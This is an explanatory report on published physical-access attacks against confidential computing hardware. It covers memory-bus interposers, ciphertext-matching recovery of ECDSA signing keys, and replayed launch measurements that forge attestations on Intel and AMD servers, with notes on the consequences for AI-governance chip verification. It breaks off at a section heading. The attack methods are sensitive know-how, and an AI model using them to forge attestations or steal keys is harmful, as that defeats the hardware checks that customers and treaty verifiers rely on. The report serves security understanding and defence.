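# Physical-access attacks on confidential computing and GPU attestation

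## How confidential computing and attestation work

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it, so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it through software. Older methods encrypt files on a disk or messages on a network, but an ordinary processor must decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine's software can then read it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell hardware meant to prevent this. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke the protection on Intel and AMD servers with cheap devices placed between the processor and its memory. Some also forged the signed statements that show a remote customer what a server is running. Both companies reply that their products were never meant to withstand attackers with physical access to a running machine. That limit may be acceptable to a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider, but it is a much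 bigger problem for AI governance proposals that would have chips report on their own use while a rival company or government holds them.

### A customer who does not trust the operator

A company that rents a server usually gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with other customers' virtual machines. The provider controls the hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, and an ordinary hypervisor can read and write everything in their memory. So can an administrator with enough privilege, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), notes that providers respond with background checks, access audits and divided networks, which restrain people but leave the access technically possible. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson,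 Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) describes hardware owners who themselves want to host other people's work without having access to it, so that customers need not trust them even to prevent accidental leaks.

Chip makers offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Software outside the TEE cannot read what is inside or change it unnoticed. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what software it started, which a remote party can check. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the effect as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. A TEE does not guarantee that the program keeps running, since the provider can always shut it down. The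 customer also now has to trust the chip maker's factories, its firmware and its custody of the master keys.

### Four products

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) came first, in 2015, with the sixth generation of Core processors, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023). SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. A password manager, for instance, can keep its vault in an enclave while the rest of the program runs outside it. *SecScale* (2024) explains that in the early client version, the processor kept a counter for each block of protected memory and mixed it into the encryption, so that every rewrite of a block effectively used a new key. A tree of checksums, with its root inside the processor, protected the counters, and the check failed if someone put an old copy of the data back into memory. The tree grew deeper and slower as the protected memory grew, and Intel capped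 that memory at 128 or 256 megabytes.

That limit on protected memory suited fingerprint matching and password vaults, but not cloud customers who wanted to run whole applications inside an enclave. Each further level of the tree would have multiplied the protected memory by eight, but added memory traffic to every access. Johnson and colleagues describe Intel's decision to remove the tree from the server version, often known as Scalable SGX. It supports up to a terabyte of enclave memory, according to Intel's current list of processors. In their comparison, both versions hold up against malicious software, but only the client version detects when an attacker with access to the hardware alters data or substitutes stale copies. The server version still hides data from such an attacker, but only if the attacker sees the encrypted form once and does not watch it change. Intel later dropped SGX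 from its desktop processors, so new buyers get the version with weaker memory protection.

Intel's second product, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. A TEE of this size is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Developers can move existing software into a CVM without rewriting it for an enclave. A TDX machine still uses a special SGX enclave to sign its attestations, so an attacker who breaks SGX on that machine can also undermine trust in TDX.

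AMD protected whole virtual machines from the start. Its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) of 2016 gave each virtual machine its own memory key, and an extension in 2017 encrypted the contents of the processor's registers whenever control passed to the hypervisor. Both assumed a hypervisor that was, in the words of AMD (2020), "benign but vulnerable". The current version, SEV-SNP (for Secure Nested Paging), assumes a malicious one. It arrived with the third generation of EPYC server processors in 2021, according to a presentation by Singh for AMD. SEV-SNP adds a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and at what address the page belongs. The processor checks this table when a virtual machine accesses its private memory, which is meant to ensure that the virtual machine either reads the value it last wrote or gets an error. The table constrains only software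 that goes through the processor, so it can't stop someone from changing the signals on the way to the memory.

Nvidia Confidential Computing extends the protected area to graphics processors (GPUs), on which most large AI models run. Nvidia introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues stress in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) that the GPU needs a CVM on the main processor, under TDX or AMD's SEV, to hold the code and data before they move to the GPU and to configure the GPU. An attacker who compromises the CVM therefore also undermines the GPU's protection, without touching the GPU. Data travels between the CVM and the GPU in encrypted form over a connection called PCIe. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes encryption on the links between GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation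 in the same server.

### Where the data is readable

Intel and AMD servers keep data unencrypted inside the processor package, including in the registers and caches (small, fast stores for data in current use). Encrypting it there would slow every operation, and the designers treat the package as secure. An engine in the memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the package and decrypts it as it returns.

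The memory bus, which lies outside the processor package, is the set of wires that carries commands, addresses and data between the processor and its memory modules. The modules are small circuit boards that plug into slots on the server's main board, and anyone who can open the case can remove them. Two industry standards for modules matter here, DDR4 and the newer, faster DDR5, and a module of one kind does not fit a slot for the other. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), third-generation Xeon server processors use DDR4, while the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 use DDR5. An attack that works only on DDR4 therefore cannot be used on the newer machines until someone builds the equipment for DDR5.

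In a dissertation on the security of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, Wilke explains that access rules in the processor keep hostile software out, while memory encryption is there to protect against physical attackers. SGX shows this most clearly. All enclaves on a machine share one memory key, so a check inside the processor stops one enclave from reading another. An attacker at the memory bus bypasses that check, and protection then depends on the strength of the encryption. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on memory protection, rates its defence of confidentiality against physical attack as partial for both SGX and TDX, and lists no protection against physical attackers replaying old data.

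An H100 GPU has its memory in the same package as the processor, and the data there is in plaintext while the GPU computes. It has no memory slots where an attacker could insert a device. An attacker would have to open the package to reach the wires between the memory and the processor, and Gu and colleagues describe opening it as difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

### One attestation, step by step

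Customers need a way to check that this protection is switched on, because an operator could run the program on an unprotected machine and claim otherwise. Attestation lets them check remotely. In the general pattern that *EnclaveX* (2026) takes from an internet standard, one party supplies checkable claims about itself and another decides whether to believe them. The process is easiest to follow on AMD's hardware, which Asad and colleagues describe in detail.

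Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records in a rented SEV-SNP machine. Its own computer acts as the verifier, which requests and checks the evidence. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the software and settings loaded into a TEE. Before anything runs, the hospital prepares the software and computes the measurement it expects. It must be able to reproduce the software byte for byte, because even a different timestamp in one file changes the hash.

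The provider's hypervisor then loads the software, and the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, measures it one memory page at a time. With SHA-384 as the hash function, each step computes:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), page address, page type, permissions)

Each digest contains the one before it, so the final value depends on every measured byte and on the order of loading. In a typical launch, it covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the initial files and the start-up options. It does not cover programs fetched later from a disk or network, unless the measured software checks them.

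The verifier sends its challenge, a previously unused random number. The CVM generates a new key pair for an encrypted connection and asks the Secure Processor for a report. In the request, it includes 64 bytes of its own choosing, enough for the random number and a hash of the new public key. The random number prevents the operator from answering with an old report. The hash is an example of binding, a cryptographic link between an attestation and a particular connection or device. It lets the hospital verify that the far end of the connection is the CVM and not another program relaying messages.

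The Secure Processor builds a report of about a kilobyte containing the measurement, the firmware versions, the security settings and the 64 bytes from the CVM, and signs it with its attestation key. The report can be trusted only if this key stays secret. The chip derives the key from secrets that AMD fuses into the silicon during manufacture and from the firmware version, so every chip has its own key and a firmware update replaces it.

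The verifier has no reason yet to trust the chip's signature, so AMD publishes a certificate for the chip's key. An intermediate AMD key signs that certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate key's certificate. The verifier checks each signature up to the root, compares the root key with a copy it already holds, and confirms that AMD has not revoked any of the certificates.

A valid signature shows only that the report was signed with an AMD key. The verifier still has to compare the measurement with the expected one, confirm that debugging is off, reject outdated firmware and check that the report contains the random number it supplied. If every check passes, the hospital sends the key that decrypts the records. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that if a CVM loads sensitive data before the checks finish, it exposes that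 data before anyone outside has verified the CVM.

Intel's procedure follows the same outline but adds a stage. *PAL*M* (2026) explains that on a TDX machine, the processor first produces a report for use within the machine, and an SGX enclave then turns it into a quote, Intel's name for a signed attestation that a remote party can check. Nvidia's GPUs sign their own reports with keys that trace back to Nvidia. A customer with an AI workload therefore has two attestations to check, one for the CVM and one for the GPU.

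### What a valid attestation leaves open

If the keys are safe, a valid report establishes that a genuine chip with known firmware started a specific piece of software. That software may still be faulty. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as identifying the software, so even a program with a hidden back door gets an accurate measurement. The report covers only the start of the CVM, so it does not reveal a later break-in.

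AMD's attestation report can include a number that identifies the chip, but it has no field in which the hardware certifies who owns the server, which building it is in or whether someone has opened the case. A customer who needs to know where a machine is must find out by other means. AMD also offers an alternative signing key, whose certificate omits the chip's number, for cloud providers that do not want customers to recognise individual chips.

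The verifier checks only that a report was signed with the right key, and it assumes that only a genuine chip can use that key. Anyone who obtains the key can sign any measurement on any computer, and the report will look valid to the verifier.

### The operator's two roles

A cloud provider controls the software that manages the server and also holds the hardware in its building. Confidential computing designs rest on opposite assumptions about these two roles. Under SEV-SNP's threat model, as Asad and colleagues describe it, the customer does not trust the provider as operator of the hypervisor but does trust it, as physical host, not to carry out invasive attacks on the machine. They also draw the trust boundary at the edge of the chip, with the memory bus on the untrusted side. These two statements are in tension, because the bus is untrusted and yet the design does not undertake to stop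 a host who taps its wires while the machine is running. The encryption on the bus does protect against a thief who steals a memory module.

AMD's 2020 white paper introducing SEV-SNP places attacks on the bus of a running machine outside the product's threat model, the stated list of attackers and attacks it is meant to withstand. After the attacks of 2025, AMD referred back to that paper in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announced no fix.

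For an ordinary cloud customer, the split can be reasonable. The likely attackers are a dishonest administrator or an intruder on the network, and the provider has locked cages and cameras to keep everyone else away from the machines, and a reputation to protect. The split fails when the likely attacker holds the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) found many applications that use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that presents a valid attestation, regardless of its location or owner. In the international AI treaties that Gloria Z considers, the party under inspection would have the chips in its own data centres and could open the cases at any time.

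## Deterministic memory encryption and what an observer of the memory bus can learn

An owner who taps the memory bus of a running server can record commands, addresses and encrypted data. The usual tool is an interposer, a device placed between a memory module and its slot (not the silicon layer of the same name inside chip packages). A passive interposer only copies the signals to a recorder. In 2025, researchers used passive interposers to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD servers. They relied on repetition in the encrypted data, without breaking the cipher or learning the memory encryption key.

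### What the addresses reveal

Addresses cross the memory bus unencrypted because standard memory modules cannot decrypt them. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, showed how much an observer can learn from the addresses alone. Their attack, Membuster, targeted a desktop Intel processor with the client version of SGX and recorded only which addresses an enclave used, not the encrypted data.

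One of the attackers' victims was Hunspell, the spell checker in LibreOffice and Firefox, which ran inside an enclave and checked a confidential document. Hunspell stores its dictionary in a table, and each lookup accesses a sequence of memory locations that depends on the word. Because the dictionary is public, the attackers could work out each word's sequence in advance and then identify the document's words from the recording. They used much the same method on Memcached, a database that they assumed held a mail server's keyword index. A single uninterrupted run of the victim program leaked most of the sensitive data.

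An observer at the bus sees a memory access only when the data is not in the processor's caches. Lee and colleagues therefore used their control of the operating system to leave the enclave less room in the cache, which sent more of its requests to the bus. The 2025 attacks also depend on controlling the operating system, partly for this reason.

Recording addresses reveals secrets only when a program's memory accesses depend on them. Developers of cryptographic software have long tried to avoid this, so an observer generally needs information from the data itself to recover a signing key.

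### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Encryption is deterministic, in the sense that matters here, if the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Current Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory this way. Intel uses a mode of the AES cipher called AES-XTS, which standards bodies first specified for storage devices such as disks. It handles data in blocks of 16 bytes:

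C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the block of data, C is the ciphertext, and E is AES encryption under a secret key. The sign ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The encryption engine derives the tweak, T, from the block's physical address and another secret, so an outsider cannot calculate it.

The tweak makes the ciphertexts of equal blocks at different addresses look unrelated. An observer can't tell that two parts of memory hold the same data, and, as Asad and colleagues point out, an attacker can't move data by copying its ciphertext to another address. But T stays the same as long as the address and the keys do, so a program that writes the same block to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Because AES is reversible, two different blocks at one address can never share a ciphertext. An observer who compares two ciphertexts from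 one address therefore knows for certain whether the data was the same.

AMD's third-generation EPYC processors encrypt memory using XEX, a close relative of XTS, with 128-bit keys. The fourth generation uses XTS with 256-bit keys. The longer key is harder to guess, but writing the same data to the same address still produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program writes a block of zeros to some address, then a block of ones, then zeros again. The ciphertexts below are made up and shortened.

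| Write | Data | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that varies on every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000… | 8f21… | 8f21… |
| 2 | ffff… | 3c07… | 3c07… |
| 3 | 0000… | 8f21… | b95e… |

With deterministic encryption, an observer without the key learns that the second write changed the data and the third restored it. The observer cannot tell from the ciphertext alone that the data was zeros, but often has a copy of the program and may know that it always clears this block at startup. In that case, the first ciphertext must be encrypted zeros, and the observer can recognise zeros at that address from then on.

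The last column shows the effect of the counters in client SGX: the third ciphertext tells the observer nothing about the first.

*Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of using the repetition. In a collision attack, the observer only checks whether a ciphertext has changed or come back. In a dictionary attack, the observer matches ciphertexts to known or partly known data, as with the zeros above. A dictionary is feasible only if the data can take few values. A 16-byte block of random data has 2^128 possible values, far too many to list. Intel's announcement on TEE.fail describes the attack as building a dictionary for "low entropy data", meaning data that is easy to guess. Programs hold a lot of such data, including counters, flags and yes-or-no decisions, and some of those decisions depend on secret keys.

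### Why constant-time code does not help

Programs can leak secrets through their behaviour, for example by running longer when a bit of the key is 1. The standard remedy is constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. A cryptographic library carefully written this way reveals little to an attacker who measures its running time or to one who records memory addresses, as in the Membuster attack.

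Wichelmann and colleagues use the constant-time swap to show why constant-time code fails to protect secrets under deterministic encryption. Suppose code must exchange two values, p and q, only if a secret bit b is 1. An ordinary program would skip the exchange when b is 0, and an observer could detect the skipped work. Constant-time code always does the same work. It turns b into a mask of all zeros or all ones, uses the mask to choose between the old value and the new one, and writes the chosen value to memory in either case.

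Some code swaps the variable p with another variable only if a secret bit b is 1, but writes to p in either case. An observer can learn b by comparing the ciphertext of p before and after the write. If b is 0, the code writes the old value back and the ciphertext stays the same. If b is 1 and the two values differ, the ciphertext changes. Many cryptographic routines perform such a swap for each bit of a secret number.

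*Obelix* (2025), which proposes a software defence, calls constant-time code particularly vulnerable to this kind of observation. In the swap, constant-time code writes a freshly computed result to the same place every time, which gives an observer ciphertexts to compare. A program that skipped the write would leave none. *CipherGuard* (2025), another defence paper, lists constant-time signing code in WolfSSL, MbedTLS and OpenSSH among the affected software.

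A secret kept in the processor's registers rather than in memory can still leak, because the operating system saves the registers to memory when it interrupts a program. Wichelmann and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers forced such interruptions to compare the saved copies. Operating systems can counter this by varying where they save the registers.

### From matching ciphertexts to a signing key

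Intel's attestation relies on ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. The curve has a public starting point G and a rule for adding points, so adding G to itself repeatedly gives 2G, 3G and so on. The sequence repeats after n steps. The private key is a number d between 1 and n − 1, and the public key is the point dG. For the values of n used in practice, nobody knows a practical way to compute d from dG on an ordinary computer.

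To sign a message, the signer first hashes it to a number h. The signer then picks a secret random number k, to be used only once, computes the point kG and takes a number r from its horizontal coordinate. The other half of the signature is:

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, again after taking the remainder. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone who has a signed quote can read r and s and calculate h, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d. If k becomes known, the equation gives up the private key:

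d = (sk − h)r⁻¹ mod n

The attestation key is therefore only as secret as the k used in each signature it produces. Both numbers have too many possible values to be found whole with a dictionary, but the signing code splits k into small pieces.

Computing kG by adding the public point G to itself k times would take longer than the age of the universe, so the code prepares a table of small multiples of G and works through k a few bits at a time. At each step it multiplies its running total by a fixed amount, selects the table entry for the next piece of k, and adds it. The code briefly stores the selected entry in a working variable in memory. Because G is public, an attacker can calculate every table entry in advance. The only secret is which entry the code selects at each step, and the ciphertext of the working variable reveals it.

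*From WireTap to TEE.fail*, an article by Max He for the security company Safeheron, gives the fullest public explanation of how the researchers did this on SGX. Intel's library splits k into digits between −16 and 16, so the working variable can hold only 33 different values. Because the tweak depends on the address, the observer needs the 33 ciphertexts for the address where the working variable will be. These are easy to obtain on SGX because all enclaves on a machine share one memory key. The researchers had their own enclave write the 33 values to that address and recorded the ciphertexts. When Intel's signing enclave later used the same address, each ciphertext matched one of the 33. At about five bits per digit, a 256-bit k takes roughly fifty matches. An observer who missed one could try all 33 values and check each resulting candidate for d against the public key.

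In a toy example of the whole calculation, n = 23, the private key is d = 7, the hash is h = 4, and the signer picks k = 5. Calculating r would take a real curve, so r is set to 9 by assumption. The signing code handles k two bits at a time, using a table of four entries numbered 0 to 3. In binary, 5 is 00 01 01, so the code selects entry 0, then entry 1, then entry 1 again.

The signer calculates h + rd = 4 + 63 = 67, which leaves 21 after division by 23. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which leaves 1 after division by 23. The signer then multiplies 14 × 21 to get 294, which leaves 18, so s is 18. The signer publishes r = 9 and s = 18.

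The observer has matched three ciphertexts to entries 0, 1 and 1, which gives k = 0 × 16 + 1 × 4 + 1 = 5. Then sk − h = 90 − 4 = 86, which is 17 modulo 23. The inverse of 9 modulo 23 is 18, because 9 × 18 = 162 = 7 × 23 + 1. The private key is therefore 17 × 18 = 306 modulo 23, which is 7.

### WireTap

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC first carried this out in the WireTap attack, published in 2025. They targeted the server version of SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory and extracted the attestation key that Intel's quoting enclave uses to sign quotes. According to SecurityWeek, the extraction took less than 45 minutes and the equipment cost less than $1,000.

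Besides the interposer, the attackers needed control of the operating system's kernel, according to Max He's article. They used it to place the signing enclave's data in the memory module they were watching, to pause the enclave between steps, and to push the working variable out of the cache so that it would cross the bus. SGX is supposed to protect enclaves even from a hostile kernel, and a server's owner already controls its kernel. The requirement matters much more for an outsider, such as a technician who can reach the hardware but has no administrator's password.

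WireTap's main limitation was that it did not work on newer Xeon servers with DDR5 memory. DDR5 is faster, and nobody had shown an inexpensive way to record its traffic.

### TEE.fail

Largely the same team removed that limit with TEE.fail, announced on 28 October 2025. Chuang and colleagues recorded DDR5 traffic on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers, again for less than $1,000. Intel also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

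The attack on the Intel machines went one level higher in the chain of signatures than WireTap had. It used a single signing operation to recover the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies and which signs the quoting enclave's attestation key. The enclave that holds this key serves both SGX and TDX, so TDX's separate memory keys for its virtual machines did not protect it. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, which a verifier takes to mean that no known security update is missing.

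*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), an Ars Technica article, calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack" without explaining which steps the three minutes include. The 2026 poster by Chuang and colleagues reports a single signing operation but no duration. Comparing the three minutes with WireTap's 45 therefore does not show that the attack became fifteen times faster. The single-signature figure is better supported and matters more in practice, because a verifier could not prevent the theft by limiting how many quotes a machine may sign.

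The researchers built a large version of the equipment and a portable one, which according to Goodin fits in a 17-inch briefcase and could be smuggled into a data centre. An intruder would still need control of the kernel and would normally have to shut the server down to fit the device under a memory module, but neither is an obstacle for the server's owner. The device can be removed once the key has been stolen, because the key keeps working.

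The equipment watches only one memory channel, whereas SGX and TDX servers need at least eight memory modules, which means sixteen channels with DDR5. Chuang and colleagues therefore had to work out how the processor spreads addresses over the modules, then steer the data they wanted onto the watched channel. This method suits an attack on a small working variable in a known piece of code, but falls far short of reading a server's whole memory. Even on the watched channel, data whose values cannot be guessed would stay hidden.

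The attack also works on enclaves other than Intel's own signing enclaves. Secret Network is a blockchain whose participants run contracts inside SGX enclaves, and all of its validators hold a copy of one master key. Chuang and colleagues could have used their stolen Intel key to pose as a validator. Instead, they took a private key directly from the Secret Network enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not have prevented.

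### Ciphertext Hiding

AMD had faced this problem some years earlier, in a form that attackers could exploit without extra hardware. The hypervisor on an SEV server could not decrypt a CVM's memory, but it could read the ciphertext, and researchers used this to extract keys from constant-time code. AMD fixed the first of these attacks in firmware, but Wichelmann and colleagues reported in 2022 that the more general ones that followed were still unfixed.

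AMD later responded with Ciphertext Hiding, available on Zen 5 server processors. When it is on, the memory controller no longer returns a CVM's ciphertext to anyone else. A customer can refuse to start a CVM without it, and the attestation report shows whether it is active. Asad and colleagues write that this closes the channel, which is true for a hypervisor but not for an interposer. The restriction applies to requests that go through the memory controller, and an interposer reads the ciphertext between the controller and the memory modules.

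Chuang and colleagues tested this on a Zen 5 machine with the feature. They recovered a signing key from a CVM running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose ECDSA code is constant-time. AMD has acknowledged that the attack compromises the confidentiality of encrypted data on a running machine.

The AMD result is narrower than the one on Intel. The stolen key belonged to a program inside the CVM and was not AMD's attestation key. AMD also gives every CVM its own memory key, so an attacker can't prepare a dictionary in a second CVM and has to work from the victim's own writes. On SGX, the researchers prepared the dictionary in a second enclave. The AMD attack may still be serious for a customer whose program signs or decrypts anything of value.

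### What the equipment costs

Chuang and colleagues contrast their budget of less than $1,000 with an earlier figure of about $170,000 for such equipment, which they call vastly overestimated. The earlier figure comes from Membuster, in which Lee and colleagues surveyed commercial analysers, and it was the purchase price of one model with a large memory. They also listed two other models for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so an attacker in 2019 who needed an analyser for only a few weeks could have rented one for about a twentieth of that purchase price.

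The cost has still fallen. A professional analyser has to keep up with memory at full speed, and the one with the large memory could record about 14 seconds of ordinary DDR4 commands before filling up. An attacker who controls the machine can run its memory more slowly and needs to record only a few short moments, so old secondhand equipment will do. The researchers say a hobbyist could assemble their equipment with simple tools. The $1,000 does not cover the server or the time of people who understand both memory signals and Intel's signing code. For a first attempt, that time was surely the greater expense, but a company or government that wanted to repeat the attack would start from published work.

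Membuster used an expensive analyser on client SGX and obtained the addresses of a spell checker's dictionary. Even a perfect recording of the data would have been useless for ciphertext matching, because client SGX's ciphertexts did not repeat. The cheap equipment used in 2025 yielded signing keys because the server processors had weaker encryption.

### Hiding the repetition in software

Intel can't fix this with an update. It told Chuang and colleagues that microcode, the low-level instructions it can load into a processor after sale, cannot change the memory encryption engine. The only defense left to programs is to avoid writing data that repeats.

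Wichelmann and colleagues built a tool that masks secrets in existing programs. Before a program writes a secret to memory, the tool XORs it with a new random number and stores that number separately, so equal secrets no longer give equal ciphertexts. If the random number has only 8 bits, an observer can expect a repeat after about 16 writes, so one version of the tool widens short writes to allow longer random numbers. Because masking everything would be slow, the tool first traces which data is secret, and it can miss some. Goodin reports that the TEE.fail team suggested a simpler layout, which fills half of every 16-byte block with a counter that starts at a random value. This takes twice the memory for the protected data.

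Either method hides the values a program writes but not the addresses it accesses, which an observer can still read as in the Membuster attack. The method must also be applied to each program separately. A customer can rebuild the software in its own CVM this way, but only Intel can rebuild the enclaves that sign Intel's attestations.

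## Missing freshness checks and attacks that alter memory traffic

WireTap and TEE.fail recorded traffic on the memory bus without changing it. An attacker who can also alter the traffic can exploit a missing freshness check. Intel and AMD server processors encrypt the data they send to memory, but they do not check that the data they read back is the latest version. BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop, published between 2024 and 2026, all exploit this. With each attack, researchers obtained attestations that had a genuine signature but a false measurement, without stealing a key.

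### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Suppose a payment service runs in a CVM and keeps a customer's balance of $900 in memory. The customer spends $800, and the program writes the new balance of $100 to the same address.

Confidentiality means that an outsider cannot learn the balance. Encryption provides this, apart from what an observer can infer from repeated ciphertexts.

Integrity means that an outsider cannot alter the balance unnoticed. Encryption alone does not provide integrity. If an attacker overwrites the ciphertext, the processor decrypts the new bytes to noise, and the program uses the noise as a balance. The usual remedy is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute from the data. The processor stores a MAC with the data and recomputes it when it reads the data. If an attacker has changed the data, the two MACs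 differ.

Freshness is the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest value written there. If a customer with a $900 balance spends $800, an attacker can record the encrypted balance and its MAC before the purchase and put both back afterwards. The processor produced the old ciphertext for that address and under the right key, so it decrypts to $900 and its MAC matches. The customer can then spend the $800 again, although the attacker has not decrypted the balance or forged anything. This is a replay attack, and neither encryption nor an ordinary MAC detects it.

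### What it costs to detect old data

To detect a replay, the processor needs a tamper-proof record of the latest write. Client SGX uses a counter for each 64-byte line, the unit in which processor and memory exchange data. The counter increases with every write and is an input to both the encryption and the MAC. If a program stores a balance of $900 at write 41 and $100 at write 42, and an attacker then replays the $900 data, the MAC check fails because the processor uses counter 42.

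The counters for a large memory do not fit inside the processor, so they are stored in the same exposed memory as the data. An attacker could restore the old counter along with the old balance. Client SGX prevents this with a tree that also counts changes to the counters. In the design *SecScale* describes, the lowest level holds the counters for the data, and each node above holds a counter for each of its children. An attacker can replay the data and every node in memory, but the result won't match the top counter, which stays inside the processor.

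The number of levels depends on the size of the memory. If each node covers eight nodes below it, every level divides the number of nodes by 8, or 2^3. A protected memory of 128 MB has 2^27 bytes, or 2^21 lines of 64 bytes, so seven levels reduce them to a single root.

| Protected memory | Lines of 64 bytes | Levels in an eight-way tree |
|---|---|---|
| 128 MB | 2^21 | 7 |
| 512 GB | 2^33 | 11 |
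| 1 TB | 2^34 | 12 |

Johnson and colleagues use the same factor of eight but give no sizes in bytes. The survey *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) gives the first two sizes in the table as the limits of client SGX and Scalable SGX. The terabyte is Intel's current limit.

In the worst case, a processor with a terabyte of protected memory would need about twelve extra reads to verify a single line. Keeping recently checked nodes in internal storage can avoid many of these reads, but it helps less when a program jumps around in a large memory. The tree also takes up space. If eight counters fill one line, the lowest level is an eighth of the size of the data, the next a sixty-fourth, and so on, for a total of a seventh. For a terabyte, that is about 146 GB of memory that a cloud provider would have to buy and could not rent out.

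Hardware designers can leave out the tree's upper levels by storing a whole level inside the processor. Johnson and colleagues considered enlarging this store, but the protected memory grows only in proportion to it, so going from 128 MB to a terabyte would take 8,192 times as much storage on the chip. Without the tree, the only remaining overhead is a small encryption delay on each access.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) points out that TDX and SEV-SNP, which have to protect the memory of whole virtual machines, also lack freshness checks. All three server designs can therefore accept old data as current.

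### The checks that replaced the tree

The tree had also protected client SGX against some software attacks, so Intel needed another defense against those. Its main concern was aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory cells. Because a processor controls access by address, a program barred from one address might reach the same data through the other. The tree let the processor detect data changed through an alias, because the data no longer matched its counter.

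Johnson and colleagues describe two replacements. Server memory has spare bits for correcting errors, and Intel uses one of them to mark every line that SGX has written. If ordinary software reads a marked line through an alias, the hardware returns a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the hardware treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

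The mark doesn't help when both addresses lie in enclave memory, since SGX has marked the line either way. Johnson and colleagues found no hardware check that would catch this while the machine is running. Instead, trusted firmware searches the enclave memory for aliases once, at startup. It also checks that the memory settings are locked, so that software can't create an alias later. This is a reasonable defence against software, but an interposer can redirect an address without changing any settings.

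### BadRAM

At start-up, a server reads the size of each memory module from a description stored on the module. In the BadRAM attack of 2024, researchers falsified the description so that a module appeared larger than it was. The processor then used extra addresses that led to memory cells already in use under other addresses. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* puts the cost of the BadRAM equipment at $10.

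BadRAM broke the protection of AMD's SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP records who owns each page in a table organised by address, so the entry for a CVM's page does not restrict access through an alias. A hypervisor could use the alias to record the CVM's ciphertext and write it back later, without the encryption key. BadRAM used this method to replay a launch measurement, so that a CVM with a back door passed attestation.

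Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on BadRAM and both of its successors. AMD's firmware now checks for aliases at start-up, much as Intel's already did for enclave memory. This works against BadRAM because BadRAM's false description creates the alias before the check runs.

### Battering RAM

Largely the same team got around the start-up checks in 2025 with Battering RAM, a roughly $50 interposer for DDR4 memory. The device passes all signals through unchanged while the server starts, so the firmware finds no alias. Later, the attacker switches it to redirect protected addresses to other locations in memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix this.

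On Scalable SGX, the attack lets the attacker read any enclave's data in plaintext. The encryption depends on the address and on a key that all enclaves share, so a line written by one enclave decrypts correctly for any other enclave that reads the ciphertext at the same address. An attacker who controls both the operating system and the interposer can get around SGX's access check by saving the victim's ciphertext and supplying it when their own enclave reads that address. They can also do the reverse to plant data in the victim's memory.

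Battering RAM achieves a much stronger result than WireTap did on the same generation of machines. WireTap had to match ciphertexts against a dictionary, so it could recover only data with few possible values. With Battering RAM, the processor does the decrypting, so the attacker can read even a random 256-bit key.

AMD gives every CVM its own key, so an attacker can't use a second CVM to decrypt the first one's memory. Battering RAM instead breaks SEV-SNP's attestation, as BadRAM did. The measurement the hospital checked in the earlier example stays in encrypted memory from launch until it goes into the report. A dishonest provider can load the hospital's genuine software once and record the encrypted measurement. It then loads a version with a back door and replaces the new encrypted measurement with the recorded one. The Secure Processor decrypts the old measurement and signs it.

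All of the hospital's checks succeed. The certificates lead to AMD's root key, the measurement is the expected one, and the report contains the hospital's random number. The public key in the report belongs to the CVM with the back door, so the hospital sets up an encrypted connection to that CVM and sends it the key that decrypts the patient records.

Battering RAM works only with DDR4, so it does not threaten newer DDR5 servers. The SGX result will also become less important over time, since Xeon 7 will be the last Intel processor to include SGX, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). TDX and SEV-SNP still lack freshness checks, however.

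### The two integrity modes of TDX

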